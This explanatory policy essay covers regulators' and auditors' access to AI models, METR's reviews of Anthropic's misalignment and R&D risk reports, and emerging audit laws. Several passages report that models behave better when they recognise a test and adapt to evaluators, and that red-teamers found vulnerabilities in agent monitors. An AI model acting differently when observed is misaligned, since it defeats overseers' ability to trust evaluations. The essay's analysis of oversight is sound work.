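Neither EU law nor US federal law expressly requires a developer to find out what computation inside its model produced a decision. Developers have to describe their systems, test them and disclose the information they already have. If a regulator wants a mechanistic explanation that nobody has produced, it generally needs to get access to the model and produce the explanation itself.

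The AI Office's power to order "explanations" comes closest to an exception. For Model B, a provider could comply by reporting two weights. For a language model, the provider might truthfully reply that it doesn't know why one applicant scored lower than another. The AI Office can fine a company for incomplete answers, and it might argue that an answer is incomplete if the company could have found the reason by rerunning the application with a different postcode. Requiring a full account of the model's circuits would go much further, and the Act does not define "explanations" clearly enough to show that legislators intended this.

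American courts make a similar distinction. A company that receives a proper request must produce existing documents, and its representative must testify about information "known or reasonably available" to the company. The company usually doesn't have to create new documents. The applicant's expert would have to carry out any new analysis, at the applicant's expense.

Developers, like lenders, therefore have a reason not to inspect their models, because they cannot be made to hand over findings they never produced. The Act's mandatory tests for discriminatory effects reduce this problem in Europe by requiring providers to examine their systems' outputs, but they give providers no reason to study the internals.

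Legally requiring developers to explain a model's mechanism could make matters worse at present. Mahale found that defensible analyses of the same model can produce contradictory statements. A developer could therefore file whichever statement it preferred, and a regulator would have trouble proving it wrong.

Requiring developers to report how they reached a finding is more realistic. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent in biology, the MIAME standard, which sets out the minimum that researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. A regulator could require the settings, test cases and failed attempts behind any claim about a model's internals. It could also order simple experiments whose results are easy to check, such as changing the postcode on 1,000 refused applications and counting how many the model then approves.

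### Confidentiality and security

Developers have a good reason to resist handing over weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its development, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it. A regulator that held weights from several companies would be an attractive target for thieves. The Commission evidently takes this risk seriously, since it asked about theft in its first requests. The same concern applies to its own systems and experts.

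The Commission's rules partly address this by requiring experts to have suitable security arrangements and keep what they learn confidential, and by letting the Commission dismiss those who fail to. The Commission also does not need to take a copy of the weights, because evaluators could run their experiments on the developer's own computers. This would preserve most of the value of white-box access at much lower risk.

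When the Commission tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass the next ones. To prevent this, the Commission can order the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's activity. But logs also help detect theft, so switching them off weakens security. It might be better for an independent party to keep the logs and release them only if there are signs of a breach.

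Output tests can answer many of the questions raised in lending and hiring disputes, and a developer can allow these tests without exposing its model's weights. The security objection is therefore weaker in most of these disputes than it is against requests to study the internals of the most capable models, which would do the most harm if misused.

Confidentiality can also keep evidence from the people it concerns. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may use information it collects through its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the Office found that a hiring tool penalised older candidates, it could order the provider to fix the tool, but a rejected candidate might not be able to use the Office's file in a discrimination case.

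A developer facing a fine from the Commission can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, including other companies' secrets, but they must not disclose any of it, even to the developer. The Commission can also require them to read the file on its premises. An applicant's expert could examine a scoring model under the same conditions, but under the regulation only the company under investigation has this option.

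## What have outside auditors been given, and what could they conclude?

Outsiders have so far learned little about the insides of the most capable models through legal powers. Most of what they know comes from access that developers chose to give. This access usually meant permission to send a model queries when Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), and they argued that this was too little for a serious audit.

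An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones will expose a fault. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make a harmful answer more likely. Diakopoulos notes that they can also retrain a copy of the model, for example to check whether a little retraining removes the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, design documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

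Developers have since given auditors more access, mainly of this last kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they let METR use internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning.

Some companies also let outsiders attack their safeguards. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to beat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research. According to METR, both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. One working attack proves that a monitor can fail, but it is harder for an auditor to reassure the public that a monitor is reliable.

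### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic published a report on this and other risks on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

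Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

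The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that outside auditors reviewed sets out eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread in their behaviour and unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Other claims concern safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or appeared only in certain contexts. It is less sure they would do so if the misalignment were widespread and unknown.

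METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A simple formula shows why limited capability can be enough:

risk = P(able) × P(willing, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and willing)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe undetected. The risk then cannot exceed 1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned and every safeguard fails. For a later model with a 50% chance of being able to do it, the same reasoning gives a limit of 50%, and the auditor needs good evidence about the other two factors. (These numbers are invented.)

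METR did not think Anthropic had that evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR could agree about the risk without knowing what the models' internal computations were doing. Similarly, a bank examiner could judge that a lender's model had harmed few people because the lender had made few decisions with it. The examiner could well be right, but couldn't use that judgment to predict what would happen if the lender used the model on a million applications.

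### What a passed test is worth

Whether a behavioural test can rule out misalignment depends on how often it would catch a misaligned model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and that a model without one always passes. If the test catches 95% of misaligned models, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is

(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.6%

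If the test catches only 20% of them, the answer is 8.2%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods concern this detection rate, which nobody knows. METR (2026) had raised a similar point in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. It disagreed with the company mainly over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

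The rate could be low partly because models may behave better when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among its report's limitations. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found in August that models also adapt to the person they think they are talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to give more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, so auditors have one fewer way to notice when a model is adapting.

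Access to a model's internals might help, since an auditor could look for signs that the model has recognised a test and try suppressing them. But the auditor would still have to show that the method works on a model with a known hidden aim, and that another auditor using different settings would reach the same finding.

### Limited capability is becoming harder to show

METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) found serious problems with a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

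If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The review is a good argument for letting outsiders read the underlying data, because someone given only Anthropic's summary could not have found the miscounted answer. It is less encouraging as a way to decide whether to release a model, since some of the evidence depended on releasing it.

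By June, METR's own tests alone were also not enough to set an upper limit on what a model could do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set such a limit, but the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

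METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of query access, during which it could see the model's reasoning. None of this required the model's weights or activations. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

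In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If auditors cannot establish what a model is unable to do, they lose METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic in October.

### Closer access and its price

Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement five days before METR published its October review, which was done on the older terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", so that outsiders can understand its systems about as well as it does. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic also gave them computers and workspace, and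 it cannot veto their risk analyses.

METR published two documents from a high-access assessment on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, which is meant to show that the risk is growing. For this review, METR had a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

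METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could see much less than METR could. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the approach to transparency METR set out on 14 October, it may also disclose that a company has made redactions and whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

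The October review drew on one document and appeared without redactions. METR drew on far more material for the November assessment and was almost certainly better informed, but the published version left out most of its best evidence. Readers were arguably less able to check METR's judgement than they had been in October, especially because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

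Cotra (2026) accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks readers should not have to trust them to make the right call on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

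Auditors also have to protect the confidential information they receive. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for querying public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a group with employee-like access to several developers will be a more valuable target.

### Which developers must hire an auditor?

All of this access was voluntary. States began to change that in 2026, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the new laws. The coalition advised legislators on some of them, so it is not a neutral observer.

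Illinois went furthest with Senate Bill 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so the auditor can compare a developer's conduct with its plan.

California has started with rules for auditors. Senate Bill 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for them. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with House Bill 797 directing a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so legislators may consider a bill in 2027.

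At the federal level, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" again means AI of any kind.) They voluntarily committed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

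The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they know the standards for the controls being audited. An auditor can start by gathering evidence, but whoever negotiates the contract in December will have to define its scope without those standards.

These audits will also do little to help a refused borrower. The Illinois law is about catastrophic risk, and a developer could pass its annual audit while a bank using its model refused people loans because of their postcodes. As Diakopoulos points out, an auditor may need access to more than one company to examine a whole system, but none of these arrangements clearly extends to the bank.

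### Who qualifies as an auditor?

The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could both keep the same promise, even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a narrow one from a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business, but her examples are good regardless of who offers them.

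Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few organisations could supply that many experts, and METR's team of six could not match every role at Anthropic.

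Chiodo also worries that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two demands are difficult to satisfy together, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Bank supervision has had the same problem, since some supervisors work on banks' premises, but those supervisors answer to a public authority and the bank cannot send them away.

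*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly for that reason. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to as well under the same rules.

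There is a strong objection to calling METR an independent auditor, but METR has avoided that title in the past. It also depends less on developers for money than an ordinary audit firm does, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In 2026 it twice called Anthropic's case inadequate, once when the company could have vetoed the review, which is not what one would expect from a captured organisation. The risk of capture is greater with less outspoken evaluators, because a developer can choose whom to invite.

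Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. Besides METR, Anthropic names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which has been its commercial partner since 2025. The accord lets companies decide whether such a partnership should disqualify an evaluator, but California's working groups could settle questions like this.

### How financial audits differ

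Supporters of AI audits often compare them with audits of company accounts, though each part of financial reporting and auditing has only a rough equivalent in AI. In the United States, a listed company prepares its accounts under detailed accounting rules, and an outside firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under those rules.

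| | Audit of a listed US company's accounts | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Financial statements and the records behind them | One section of a risk report |
| Standard for the claim | Generally accepted accounting principles | None; "low" risk is a matter of judgement |
| Standard for the work | Rules of a public oversight board, which also inspects audit firms | METR's own methods |
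| Rules on independence | Set by law and regulators; no shares in the client and no designing its financial systems | Disclosure by METR |
| If the auditor is careless | Regulators can impose penalties, and investors can sue in some cases | Mainly damage to METR's reputation |

AI audits may differ most from financial audits in what there is to check. Two accountants can disagree about a company's profits, but both know which rules apply. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather outsiders spent their time producing new evidence than verifying statements. That seems right for a claim such as "misalignment risk is low". But an auditor could test a narrower claim now, such as "our monitor reviews every session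 in which an agent can change our code", by sampling those sessions and checking whether the monitor reviewed each one.

Accountants have begun to do this kind of work. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC, which combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

Financial audit also shows that rules alone are not enough. Arthur Andersen had professional standards to follow when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, but in 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Both companies collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress created the oversight board and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

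Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. If a company sells shares using false audited accounts, investors can sue the auditor, which has to show that it made a reasonable investigation. An AI evaluator could face an ordinary negligence claim, but the person suing would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, and then say what a competent evaluator would have done differently. Without agreed standards, the court would have to decide the second question by weighing one expert's opinion against another's.
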